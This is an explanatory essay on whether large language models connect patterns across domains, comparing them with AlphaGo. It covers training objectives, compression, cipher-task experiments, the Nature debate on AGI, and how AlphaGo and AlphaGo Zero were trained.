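# Whether language models connect patterns across domains, and how they compare with game-playing systems such as AlphaGo

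## The claim about language models and the comparison with AlphaGo

A large language model is a computer program that reads and writes text using a neural network, a long series of simple calculations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude run on such models. Developers first train the network to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents, and the finished systems can answer questions in law, chemistry, music and mathematics. One common explanation for this range is that predicting text gives a network a general ability to connect patterns from different fields.

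People usually compare language models with AlphaGo, a program that DeepMind built to play the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, then one of the strongest professional players, by four games to one. It could only play Go. In arguments about language models, some people now cite AlphaGo as the kind of narrow system that these models have moved beyond, while others cite it to show that a system can have superhuman skill without any general ability.

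### How next-token prediction works

A token is a word or a piece of a word, the unit in which a language model reads and writes. Training repeats these steps over an enormous number of passages:

1. The network receives the beginning of a passage, such as "She put the kettle on and made a cup of".
2. It calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. "Tea" might get 0.6 and "coffee" 0.2, while tens of thousands of other tokens share the rest.
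3. The training program looks up the token that actually comes next in the passage and calculates the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse.
4. The program changes each weight slightly, in the direction that would have made the loss smaller.

The loss for one token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true next token:

loss = −log p(true next token | all the tokens before it)

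If the passage continues with "tea", a network that gave "tea" a probability of 0.6 has a loss of about 0.51, using natural logarithms. The loss would be about 4.6 at a probability of 0.01 and zero at a probability of 1. Training reduces the average loss over all the text. The formula has no term for subject matter, so a token in a contract counts as much as one in a recipe or a chess commentary. It doesn't directly reward connections between fields, though theorists have argued that such connections may help reduce the loss.

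To write, the model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text.

This first stage, which developers call pretraining, produces a base model. Today's leading models then go through further stages, including fine-tuning, in which developers continue the training on a smaller, chosen set of data, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program rewards good outcomes. *large language models are general but not that general*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes much of this work as proceeding task by task. A laboratory that wants better answers about a niche of finance may find or generate a lot of data on it, and a laboratory that wants a model to use a web browser may build many simulated environments for practice.

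So "only a next-token predictor" describes just the first stage of a modern model's training. An ability in a finished model may have come from any stage, so researchers can credit it to text prediction only if they find it in a base model or show in some other way that the later stages did not produce it.

The training methods also differ less than they appear to. AlphaGo's training began with prediction. Dean (2026) explains in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that its first network was trained on about 30 million moves by strong human players to assign probabilities to the next move. Self-play, in which the program plays against copies of itself, came afterwards. Demis Hassabis (2026), a co-founder of the company DeepMind, writes in *From games to biology and beyond* that the latest Gemini models use some of the techniques DeepMind pioneered with AlphaGo. The clearest difference is that AlphaGo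 learned from Go, while language models learned from text about nearly everything.

### Four meanings of "connecting patterns across domains"

A domain is a set of tasks with its own objects and rules, such as Go, organic chemistry or contract law. People who say a system connects patterns across domains may mean any of four things.

Breadth is having skills in many domains. Someone who can mend a bicycle and read Portuguese has breadth, even if neither skill has ever helped with the other.

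Transfer occurs when training in one domain changes performance in another. A tennis player who takes up squash may start ahead of other beginners because of quick footwork, but may also have to unlearn a stiff wrist. The stiff wrist is an example of negative transfer, in which earlier training makes performance worse.

Combination means using knowledge from two domains on one problem. For example, a tenant with a mouldy bathroom wall needs to know something about both condensation and the lease to work out who should pay for the repair.

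An analogy applies the relations among one set of objects to another set. Someone who explains an electric circuit as water in pipes matches voltage to pressure and current to flow. The analogy is useful because the relations between these quantities also match. A greater resistance reduces the current just as a narrower pipe reduces the flow of water.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. The neighbour shows breadth but not necessarily transfer. The squash player shows transfer without facing a problem that calls for both sports at once, and the tenant may have learned about condensation and leases separately, without either helping with the other. Analogy and breadth are easy to confuse, since many school textbooks compare circuits with water pipes, and a model that produces the comparison may simply have read it there. High marks in twenty examination subjects therefore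 establish breadth but not the other three, which are the subject of much of the excitement. Hassabis hopes for systems that can "find underlying structure and connections between different subject areas", which describes combination and analogy, and he presents this as something that future breakthroughs will need.

### AlphaGo as a foil

In 2023 two computer scientists, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, set language models against a line of older systems that included AlphaGo and the chess computer Deep Blue. Each older system did a single task or a fixed set of tasks. Language models, they wrote, "perform competently even on novel tasks they were not trained for". Their conclusion concerned generality, and getting from there to connected patterns takes a further premise. Written out, the argument runs:

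1. AlphaGo had superhuman skill in one domain and no skill in any other.
2. Language models have competent skill in many domains.
3. One system can be competent in so many domains only if it connects patterns between them. *(This premise needs evidence.)*
4. Therefore language models connect patterns across domains.

Nobody disputes the description of AlphaGo, and few people now dispute that language models have breadth. The third premise is harder to establish, because a large enough collection of separate skills would look the same from outside. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares raised that possibility in *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, written in the summer of 2025 for the website of their book about the dangers of AI. They guessed that GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, had memorised far more shallow patterns than a child uses, while the child relies on something deeper.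 The laboratories' task-by-task work makes this guess more plausible, since developers add some of a finished model's breadth one piece at a time.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig mentioned two abilities that go beyond breadth. One is translating between two languages with no example translations between them in the training data, which would be a kind of transfer. The other is performing a task the user just made up, such as finding "equiantonyms", words with opposite meanings and the same number of letters. That task requires combining knowledge of meaning and spelling. These abilities are better evidence for the third premise than a long list of subjects would be, but the essay includes no measurements of either.

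### AlphaGo as a warning

Other writers draw the opposite lesson. In the second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that its engineers estimated a human would choose about once in 10,000 times. Lee had thought of the program as a probability calculator and changed his mind on seeing it: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." One of the engineers, whom Dean also quotes, called AlphaGo "really a very, very simple program". Whatever one makes of the word "creative", the move told nobody anything about what AlphaGo could do away from a Go board. As an argument about language models:

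1. AlphaGo's play was superhuman and struck observers as a sign of something larger.
2. AlphaGo nevertheless had no ability outside Go.
3. The successes of language models resemble AlphaGo's in the respects that kept AlphaGo narrow. *(This premise needs evidence.)*
4. Therefore those successes do not show a general ability.

Without the third premise, the example shows only that great skill in one domain does not guarantee skill in another, which defenders of language models accept. The conclusion is also modest, since it removes a reason for believing in a general ability but gives no reason to think the ability is absent.

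In October, after OpenAI had released several hundred mathematical results from its models, the astrophysicist Adam Frank (2026) supplied a version of the missing premise in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* Frank argues that mathematics works by formal rules, as chess and Go do, so machines that apply such rules step by step were always going to succeed at it. The rest of science depends on experiments in a messy physical world, so he thinks success in mathematics has limited implications for it.

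Part of this is persuasive, since a proof can be checked exactly, like a won game, and a hypothesis about an ecosystem cannot. But Frank's description of how the games fell is too simple for Go. Dean puts the tree of possible Go games at roughly 10^360 positions, far too many to enumerate, and AlphaGo coped because its networks had learned to recognise promising moves and positions. A larger difference is that AlphaGo had only ever seen Go, whereas the models now doing mathematics are often the same ones that do other work. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams (2026) reports in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that others have since verified the proof independently. Claude also writes software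 and summarises contracts, which again demonstrates breadth but does not show whether anything it learned from that work helped with the proof.

The warning also applies to methods of testing. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that researchers lack adequate ways to measure machine cognition. The article gives the cautionary example of Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up unintended cues from the people asking the questions. Its answers were correct, and only changing the test conditions revealed that it relied on those cues.

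Some people cite AlphaGo to make a point that bears on neither argument. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) describes it as the "first rumblings" of a trend that became more pronounced with language models. His claim is about the pace of progress and could be true whether or not language models connect patterns across domains.

### Grading performance and generality separately

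Both arguments depend on keeping skill apart from range, and one well-known scheme does exactly that. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, proposed a table for systems on the way to artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a term that usually means a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. The rows grade performance, which they also call depth. The columns separate narrow systems, which handle a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, from general ones, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Their placements, as of September 2023, were these (a level 0, for ordinary software, is left out):

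| Level | Standard of performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri; leading language models on some tasks | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Spelling and grammar checkers | None yet |
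| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaZero and Stockfish (board games), AlphaFold (protein structures) | None yet |

AlphaGo was thus rated three levels above ChatGPT in performance, though it was classed as narrow. A general system's level depends on its performance on most tasks. ChatGPT could write competent short essays and simple code, but it stayed at level 1 because it was weak in mathematics and unreliable about facts. Morris and colleagues held that generality has little value if the answers are not reliably correct, so they disagreed with Agüera y Arcas and Norvig.

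The placements are now out of date, especially the remark about weak mathematics. The separation of the two scales has held up better. However, the table does not address whether a system connects its domains, because its first principle is to judge capabilities and disregard the processes that produce them. A system that connects its domains would therefore receive the same grade as one that stores them separately if they performed equally well. The requirement to learn new skills is the most relevant to transfer, but the table gives no test for it.

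### The argument in *Nature*

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) argues that the higher general levels are no longer empty, because current language models have general intelligence by reasonable standards. A philosopher, a linguist and two data scientists made this argument in an invited comment in *Nature* in February 2026. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California San Diego, explains that they define general intelligence as breadth across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, combined with strong performance within those domains. By their definition, it does not require working the way humans do, nor does it require perfection or mastery of everything, since no human has either.

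The authors sort the evidence into three tiers of rising difficulty. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is expert performance, such as gold medals at olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The authors argue that the leading models had met both standards. The third tier is revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few humans achieve, and their argument does not depend on it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis nine months later belongs in this tier, although a human mathematician worked on it with the model.

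Chen and colleagues recognise, as the AlphaGo comparison warns, that superhuman skill at one task is not general intelligence. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on a news site for philosophers, quotes their remark that "a pocket calculator lacks it, despite superhuman ability at calculations". They infer intelligence from behaviour, as people do with one another, without examining how the models work internally. Even if their whole argument is right, it does not establish whether the models connect what they have learned, because breadth and depth together do not amount to transfer, combination or analogy.

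*Nature* published a reply that makes a similar complaint. In the longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that AGI originally meant flexible competence and the ability to apply what was learned to new situations, and that success on many benchmarks (standardised tests for AI systems) does not amount to this. Benchmarks isolate narrow skills, and developers can train towards them. Similar behaviour can also come from different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, and then sorted pictures they had never seen, but this is little evidence that they could reason flexibly about anything else. The paper also cites language models that were asked to rate the reliability of news sources. Their final ratings often matched those of human judges, but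 the models stayed confident when the evidence was thin and the humans held back.

Part of the reply is already out of date. It plays down AI mathematics as the recombination of existing techniques on sometimes obscure problems, but the Riemann hypothesis is not obscure. This doesn't affect the reply's point about inference from behaviour. However, the reply gives little support for its most relevant claim here, that current systems fall short in "cross-domain transfer without task-specific tuning". It cites no experiment that trains a model in one domain and measures the effect in another. The shortfall may be real, but the reply asserts it without such evidence, much as its opponents assert the ability.

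In responses on Daily Nous, the philosopher Will Conner suggested that a generally intelligent system must, among other things, be able to transfer knowledge across domains. Another philosopher, Tim Maudlin, revived an old thought experiment in which a look-up table with a stored answer for every possible input passes any typed test without any intelligence. Such a table would have unlimited breadth and no connections, so breadth does not have to involve connection. But Maudlin grants that the table would be larger than the visible universe, and no actual network works that way. The example therefore doesn't settle whether real networks, which have far less room, connect patterns across domains.

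*AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026), a further reply in *Nature*, disputes the comparison between humans and machines. It argues that we attribute intelligence to people because we have no other explanation of their behaviour, whereas we can already explain the behaviour of language models by the statistical optimisation of token prediction. Reinforcement learning makes that description incomplete. More seriously, as Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the original comment, told Johnson of these models, "we lack a detailed account of how their abilities emerged". Optimisation of token prediction explains how the weights came to have their values, but not what the network computes with them. Vannacci's argument therefore leaves open whether the result is a collection of separate skills or a system of shared patterns.

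## Theoretical arguments about what predicting text can teach

Supporters and critics of the claim that language models connect patterns across domains both reason from the training objective, although it does not show what a network computes. They ask what a network would have to compute to predict text well, and which ways of doing so would take up the least room in its weights. The two sides reach different answers.

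### Predicting a medical report

The supporters start from the fact that most text describes something. *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives the example of a hospital report in which a patient becomes confused and starts to shake on the third day of a stay. The next sentence begins "Serum ammonia levels were found to be". A network might assign a probability of 70% to "elevated", 20% to "normal", and 10% to the rest of its vocabulary. The next word in the report is "normal".

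The loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61 nats (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). If the network had given "normal" 50%, the loss would have been about 0.69. The training program changes the weights to raise the score of "normal" and lower the scores of the other words. In the usual design, the push on each word's score equals the error in its probability. The probability should have been 1 for "normal" and 0 for "elevated", so the score of "normal" gets an upward push of 0.8 and the score of "elevated" gets a downward push of 0.7. Calculations in the network that favoured "elevated" lose a little influence.

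The doctor who wrote the report copied down a measurement, but the network has to estimate it from the earlier text, and the quality of the estimate depends on which facts it uses. In an invented example, 1,000 reports contain this sentence, which continues with "elevated" in 700 of them and "normal" in 300. A network that uses only the sentence itself can do no better than predict 70% and 30%, for an average loss of 0.61. Suppose half the patients have liver disease, which an earlier page of their reports mentions, and ammonia is high in 95% of these patients and 45% of the others. A network that takes the earlier page into account can reduce the average loss to 0.44. Linking the liver to ammonia can therefore lower a network's loss even though the loss formula has no term for medicine.

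Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, made a more general version of the argument in March 2023, in an interview that Dwarkesh Patel published as *Ilya Sutskever*. He said that to predict the next token well, a network has to understand the "underlying reality" that produced it. What people write depends on their thoughts and feelings, so a good enough predictor would need to model those too. Sutskever also thought that such a network might be able to predict how someone wiser than any real person would answer, so learning from human text might not limit it to human ability.

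How much a network must learn depends on how well it has to predict. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a very small network might only ever learn to write "medical-tinged gibberish", and programs that guess each word from the previous two or three existed long before language models. They think large models do more than this because of how those models compare with doctors on medical tests, which is empirical evidence, not part of the theory. Even good prediction may require less than the word "understand" suggests. In the example, the network's predictions improve entirely because it knows that liver disease and high ammonia go together. Knowing the reason, that a healthy liver clears ammonia from the blood, would reduce the loss only where it improved some further prediction.

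Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares training to evolution to distinguish the training objective from the calculations a model learns to perform. Natural selection shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, yet a person doing a sum is not thinking about either. The comparison is a good answer to critics who see only word statistics in a language model. It also weakens the supporters' case, because nobody can then infer from a low loss that the network contains a model of, say, the liver.

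On the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares also use AlphaGo to argue that human data does not limit how capable an AI can become. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, overtook the best human players after three days of self-play, without any human games. They add that none of this shows that language models will learn enough to automate science. AlphaGo is also an awkward example of connecting fields, because an accurate model of one domain does not imply any link to another, so the supporters need a further argument.

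### One rule for two fields

The argument is that a network has a fixed number of weights, and if two fields follow the same rule, storing it once uses fewer of them than storing it twice.

Radioactive decay and the clearance of many drugs from the body are a convenient case. In both, the fraction that remains after time t is

fraction remaining = (1/2)^(t/h)

where h is the half-life, the time in which half of the substance disappears. Iodine-131, which hospitals use to treat thyroid disease, has a half-life of about eight days, so a quarter remains after 16 days. Caffeine has a half-life of about five hours in a typical adult, so a quarter remains after ten hours.

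Suppose the training text gives the fraction remaining for 50 isotopes and 50 drugs, at 20 different times each. Suppose also that the rule itself takes 30 numbers to store, and that connecting a field to a rule stored elsewhere takes another five. A network could then store the material in three ways:

| Arrangement | Facts about each substance | Rules and connections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
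| Two tables of fractions | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| A separate rule for each field | 100 half-lives | 60 | 160 |
| One shared rule | 100 half-lives | 30 + 10 | 140 |

The shared rule takes the fewest numbers to store, as the supporters would expect, but nearly all of the saving comes from finding a rule within each field, which removes 1,840 numbers. Sharing the rule between the fields removes only 20 more. If m fields use a rule that takes R numbers to store, and each connection takes c, then sharing saves (m − 1)R − mc. With ten fields instead of two, this saving grows from 20 to 220. The argument is therefore strongest for rules that are useful almost everywhere, such as those of arithmetic or logic, and weakest for an obscure link between two specialised fields, which is the kind people have in mind when they hope for surprising discoveries.

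Besides saving storage, sharing lets training in one domain improve performance in another. If the network has already learned the half-life rule from physics, a single half-life is enough to predict all 20 values for a new drug. But sharing can do harm. The body removes alcohol at a roughly constant rate over much of the usual range of concentrations, so a network that applied the half-life rule to alcohol would predict badly and would have to store an exception.

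A real network does not store facts as separate entries, and ordinary training does not penalize it for every weight it uses. If it has spare capacity, it can store a second copy of a rule without a penalty. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how much spare capacity the network has, which is not part of the theory.

### Prediction as compression

Researchers often make the same argument in terms of file compression. A compressor gives short codes to likely content and long codes to unlikely content, and the ideal code for a token with probability p has a length of −log₂ p bits. This is the training loss in different units. The 1.61 nats for "normal" are about 2.3 bits, and 0.69 nats is one bit. A technique called arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a compressor:

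1. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1.
2. It divides the interval among the possible next tokens, in proportion to their predicted probabilities.
3. It keeps the part that belongs to the actual next token and repeats the division for the token after that.
4. At the end of the text, it stores a short binary number that lies inside the remaining interval.

Good predictions leave a wide interval, so a number inside it needs few digits. Another computer with the same model can retrace the divisions and recover the text exactly.

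In August 2023 Sutskever used this equivalence to argue that one body of data can help with another, in a talk whose transcript appears in *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"*. Take two files, X and Y, and write L for the length of a file after compression. A good compressor can use patterns in X to shorten Y, so

L(X and Y together) ≤ L(X) + L(Y)

The gap between the two sides measures how much shared structure the compressor found in X and Y. If X contains the texts about isotopes and Y those about drugs, the gap corresponds to the 20 numbers that the shared rule made unnecessary.

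The ideal compressor would find the shortest program that outputs both files, but no computer can carry out that search in general. Sutskever proposed that training a large network approximates the search, because the network behaves like a small computer and training looks for a good program to run on it. He admitted that the theory still involved "lots of waving of hands", and that there is a simpler explanation for the behaviour of GPT models, which is that they learn which text tends to follow which. He also pointed out that X may be useless for predicting Y, in which case even the ideal compressor would find no shared structure to use.

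Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) tested the idea on images and speech in *Language Modeling Is Compression*. They cut photographs into small grey patches and recorded speech into short pieces, and converted both into strings of 2,048 bytes. They then compressed a gigabyte of each with Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights trained on websites, computer code and books. The images shrank to 48.0% of their original size according to the paper's table of results, or 43.4% according to its abstract. The speech shrank to 21.0% according to the table, or 16.4% according to the abstract. On either set of figures, Chinchilla compressed the data more than formats designed for images and audio. PNG reduced the images to 58.5%, and FLAC reduced the speech to 30.3%.

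This comes close to zero-shot transfer, meaning transfer to a new domain without further training. Delétang and colleagues thought it possible but unlikely that the training data included some images or sound encoded as text. But the patterns involved are probably quite simple. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, and sounds repeat. A model could exploit both by picking up repetitions and trends from earlier in the input, and Chinchilla's compression did improve as it got further into each string. The experiment is good evidence of a general ability to continue sequences, but much weaker evidence that a model connects what it has learned about one subject to what it has learned about another.

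Text prediction does not always produce even this skill. The researchers trained a network of 3.2 million weights on Wikipedia alone. It compressed Wikipedia articles to 17% of their size, but it made the images and the speech more than twice as large. Chinchilla was far bigger and had read far more varied text, and the experiment does not separate the effects of size and training data. Chinchilla also compresses the data only if its weights are not counted. They take up about 140 gigabytes, about 140 times the size of the original one-gigabyte file. The weights would matter less with a much larger file, but this test does not show that Chinchilla had found a short description of the data.

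### Shallow rules and common tasks

Critics can accept this arithmetic and still expect a network to learn a collection of shallow rules, because the loss is an average over tokens. If knowing a stock phrase raises the probability of the right token from 0.5 to 0.9, the loss on that token falls by 0.59. If the phrase affects one token in 1,000, the average loss falls by about 0.0006. A principle of chemistry might raise the probability from 0.1 to 0.9, which lowers the loss on that token by 2.2. But if the principle matters for only one token in a million, the average falls by about 0.000002, less than a two-hundredth as much. A network can therefore improve for a long time by learning stock phrases and familiar types of question. However, a principle used in many fields lowers the average loss more than one used in a single field, because it affects more tokens.

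McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, drew a testable prediction from this kind of reasoning. (Autoregression here means next-token prediction.) Models should do better on tasks that are common in their training text than on rare tasks of the same difficulty, even when a fixed procedure gives the answer. The researchers tested two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on eleven tasks. One was to decode a shift cipher, in which the writer replaces each letter with the one a certain number of places further along the alphabet. A shift of three is common in text because Julius Caesar used it, while a shift of two is rare. The results for GPT-4 included these:

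| Task | Common version | Accuracy | Rare version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | Shift of three | 76% | Shift of two | 2% |
| Spell out a word from a list of words | Take first letters | 76% | Take second letters | 3% |
| Apply a formula | Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |

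Sorting served as a check because alphabetical order comes up about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order in a large sample of web text, while ascending and descending order for numbers are about equally common. GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well in both directions, with 82% and 80% accuracy. It also spelled words almost perfectly, so trouble with individual letters does not explain the cipher results.

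The probability of the answer mattered as well. With a shift of 13, which online forums use to hide spoilers, GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but only 13% of sentences made of unlikely words in a jumbled order. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

P(answer | coded message) ∝ P(coded message | answer) × P(answer)

Only one answer fits a coded message, so the last factor should make no difference. But if the network has learned the cipher imperfectly, several answers remain possible, and it tends to give the most ordinary one. GPT-4 decoded a message with a shift of 12 as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet", when it actually meant "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning".

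Someone who can count back three letters can also count back two. Either GPT-4 had no general procedure for counting back any given number of letters, or it could not use one reliably. If a skill does not carry over from one cipher to a very similar one, there is less reason to assume that skills carry over between chemistry and law. However, McCoy and colleagues claimed only that rare tasks are harder for such models, not impossible, and in most experiments they asked for the answer without encouraging intermediate steps.

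Their follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning...* (2024), supports this caution. It tested o1, an OpenAI model that works through a problem before answering and was trained partly by reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. On the original tasks, o1 did about equally well on the common and rare versions, with 100% for first letters and 99.9% for second letters. The old pattern returned on harder material. When every word in a list began with the same letter, o1 was better at alphabetical order than at the reverse. Its accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. It also generated more tokens while working through the rare versions of the cipher and letter tasks, even where its accuracy was the same.

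Both sets of scores come from old models, but the improvement between them is still relevant. After further training, a model could use a procedure on rare versions of a task almost as well as on common ones, so the gaps in GPT-4's scores were not a permanent limit of language models. This also means that a general procedure in a current model may come as much from reinforcement learning as from text prediction.

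### Skill and the efficiency of learning

François Chollet, the creator of the ARC puzzles, which test whether a system can work out unfamiliar rules from a few examples, objects to using performance as the measure at all. In *Deep Learning with Python*, his textbook, he defines intelligence as an efficiency ratio. In rough form:

intelligence = range of new situations handled well / (experience + built-in knowledge)

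Skill at a fixed task is a poor measure of this ratio, because engineers can raise skill by adding data or hand-written rules. The human games AlphaGo learned from, its self-play and its hand-designed search method all belong in the denominator, while the new situations it could handle were all within Go. A language model handles a much wider range of situations, but it needs text on the scale of the web to do so. On Chollet's account, both systems have a great deal of skill and little intelligence. This comparison is only qualitative, because both halves of the ratio are hard to measure.

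Sutskever has moved somewhat towards this position. In November 2025 he told Patel that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who becomes one of the best competitive programmers after practising for 10,000 hours. Most people would expect a better career from a second student who does very well after 100 hours. Sutskever also said that it is very hard to tell how a model relies on its pretraining data, which makes his 2023 argument harder to test.

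Language models look very inefficient if all of pretraining counts as experience. If pretraining instead plays the part that evolution plays for humans, only the examples a model needs afterwards should count, and the comparison with humans becomes more favourable. Sutskever accepts that evolution may explain why people learn to see and move so easily. He doubts that it explains how efficiently they learn mathematics and programming, which are too recent for natural selection to have prepared anyone for them. The number of examples needed after pretraining is the more useful measure for studying transfer, because a model that has learned reusable patterns should need fewer examples in a new field.

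Chollet's view has changed since he introduced the puzzles in 2019. In the 2025 text of his book, he still maintains that prediction alone is not enough. He writes that models trained only on prediction grew about 50,000-fold in those years but made little progress on the puzzles. However, he regards o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI previewed in December 2024, as the first AI model to show signs of genuine "fluid intelligence", the ability to handle unfamiliar kinds of problems. He attributes this to test-time adaptation, in which a system searches for a solution or adjusts itself while working on the problem. He still considers o3 inefficient because its best result cost more than $20,000 per puzzle.

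His main complaint now is that networks, though they acquire abstractions fairly well during training, cannot recombine them to suit a new situation without some form of adaptation. To fill this gap, he proposes program synthesis, an automatic search for short programs that fit a few examples, with neural networks guiding the search. Some of the book's remarks about current models are badly out of date. It describes language models as helpless with anything that has no direct equivalent in their training data, which is hard to reconcile with the new mathematical results such models have since produced. Those results don't contradict his narrower claim about prediction alone, because the models that produced them had other training and reason at length before they answer.

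Chollet also agrees with the supporters that a small number of basic patterns recur everywhere in different combinations. He gives the resemblance between gravity and electromagnetism as one example. If he is right, a network has plenty of shared rules to find.

### Whether training finds the shared rule

The example of isotopes and drugs shows why theory cannot settle the question. A network with two copies of the half-life rule and a network with one shared copy can give the same probabilities for every sentence in the training text, and so have the same loss. Training changes the weights in small steps, each of which reduces the loss. Once both copies work, there is almost no error left to correct, so there is hardly any pressure to merge them, even if merging would free room for something else. Sutskever's ideal compressor would find the shorter arrangement because, unlike ordinary training,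 it considers every possible program.

The critics' argument has a similar gap. The frequency of a task may predict how soon and how reliably a network learns it, but this does not show that a larger network trained on more text would stop at shallow rules.

The two networks would behave differently if someone trained both further on isotopes alone. In the network with the shared rule, any change to that rule would also change the predictions about drugs, while the network with separate copies could learn the new material without changing its predictions about drugs.

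## Transfer experiments with AlphaGo-type systems

Researchers need a reliable score in two fields to find out whether training in one affects skill in the other. Board games provide such a score because every game has a result, and a computer can play hundreds of games to compare two networks. This makes AlphaGo and its successors convenient for measuring transfer. AlphaGo could only play Go, and arguments about these systems usually rest on that fact. It has several possible explanations, only some of which involve connecting patterns.

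### How AlphaGo worked

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the 361 points of a 19×19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. A typical position allows about 250 moves and a typical game lasts about 150, so no program can check every continuation. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe how AlphaGo narrowed the search with two kinds of neural network. A policy network suggested which moves were worth examining, and a value network estimated who was winning. DeepMind trained them in three stages:

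1. It trained a policy network to predict the moves of strong human players, using positions from 160,000 games on an internet Go server. The loss formula was the same as for next-token prediction, with moves in place of tokens.
2. It copied the weights into a new policy network, which played against earlier versions of itself. The training program made this network's moves more likely after a win and less likely after a loss.
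3. It trained the value network to predict the winner from 30 million positions, one from each of 30 million self-play games.

The most accurate network from the first stage predicted 57.0% of expert moves in positions it had not trained on, compared with the previous record of 44.4%. That version averaged its predictions over eight rotated and mirrored copies of the board, which made it nearly eight times slower. In matches, DeepMind used a faster network with 55.4% accuracy because the extra speed allowed a deeper search. After one day of self-play, the new policy network won more than 80% of its games against the network that had only imitated humans.

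DeepMind trained an early version of AlphaGo's value network on complete human games, in which successive positions differ by one stone but share the same result. The network memorised the results of individual games, and its average squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. When it was trained on only one position from each game, the errors were almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234. The same type of network could therefore memorise separate cases or learn a more general pattern, depending on the data.

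During a match, AlphaGo used the networks to guide a tree search, which builds a branching record of possible continuations. For each move in the tree, the program stored the policy network's probability for the move (P), the number of times the search had tried it (N) and the average result so far (Q). It then repeated these steps thousands of times:

1. Starting from the current position, follow the move with the highest value of Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N), until the path reaches the edge of the tree.
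2. Score the position there by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a very fast play-out to the end of the game.
3. Update Q and N for every move along the path.

Because of the term u, the search starts with moves that a human expert would probably consider, then gradually turns to others. If a move with a P of 0.4 has been tried 99 times, its u is proportional to 0.004. An untried move with a P of 0.01 has a larger u, proportional to 0.01, so the search will try it unless its Q is much worse. When time ran out, AlphaGo played the move it had tried most often.

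AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs while running on a single machine. In October 2015, a larger version beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to none.

### What the successors removed

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe AlphaGo Zero, which began with random moves and learned entirely from self-play. It had one network in place of two, with one output for moves and another for the expected result. Apart from a small penalty on large weights, its loss for each position was

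loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

Here z is the result of the game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and v is the network's prediction of z. For each move a, p(a) is the probability from the network alone and π(a) is the probability from the completed search. The second part of the formula is the same imitation loss as before, except that the network imitates the program's own search instead of a human expert. The search usually finds better moves than the network alone, so imitating it improves the network, and the improved network makes the next search stronger.

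After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design to predict human moves. It predicted them more accurately than AlphaGo Zero's network did but was weaker at Go, and AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first 24 hours of training.

Silver and colleagues compared separate networks for choosing moves and predicting winners with a single network that did both. The single network was slightly worse at predicting moves but better at predicting results, and it raised playing strength by around 600 Elo points, enough to win about 97% of games. Some of the gain came from speed, since the program had only one network to run. They attributed more of it to the shared representation that the network had to learn for the two tasks. This is a good example of a single network benefiting from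 training on two tasks, though both tasks were about Go.

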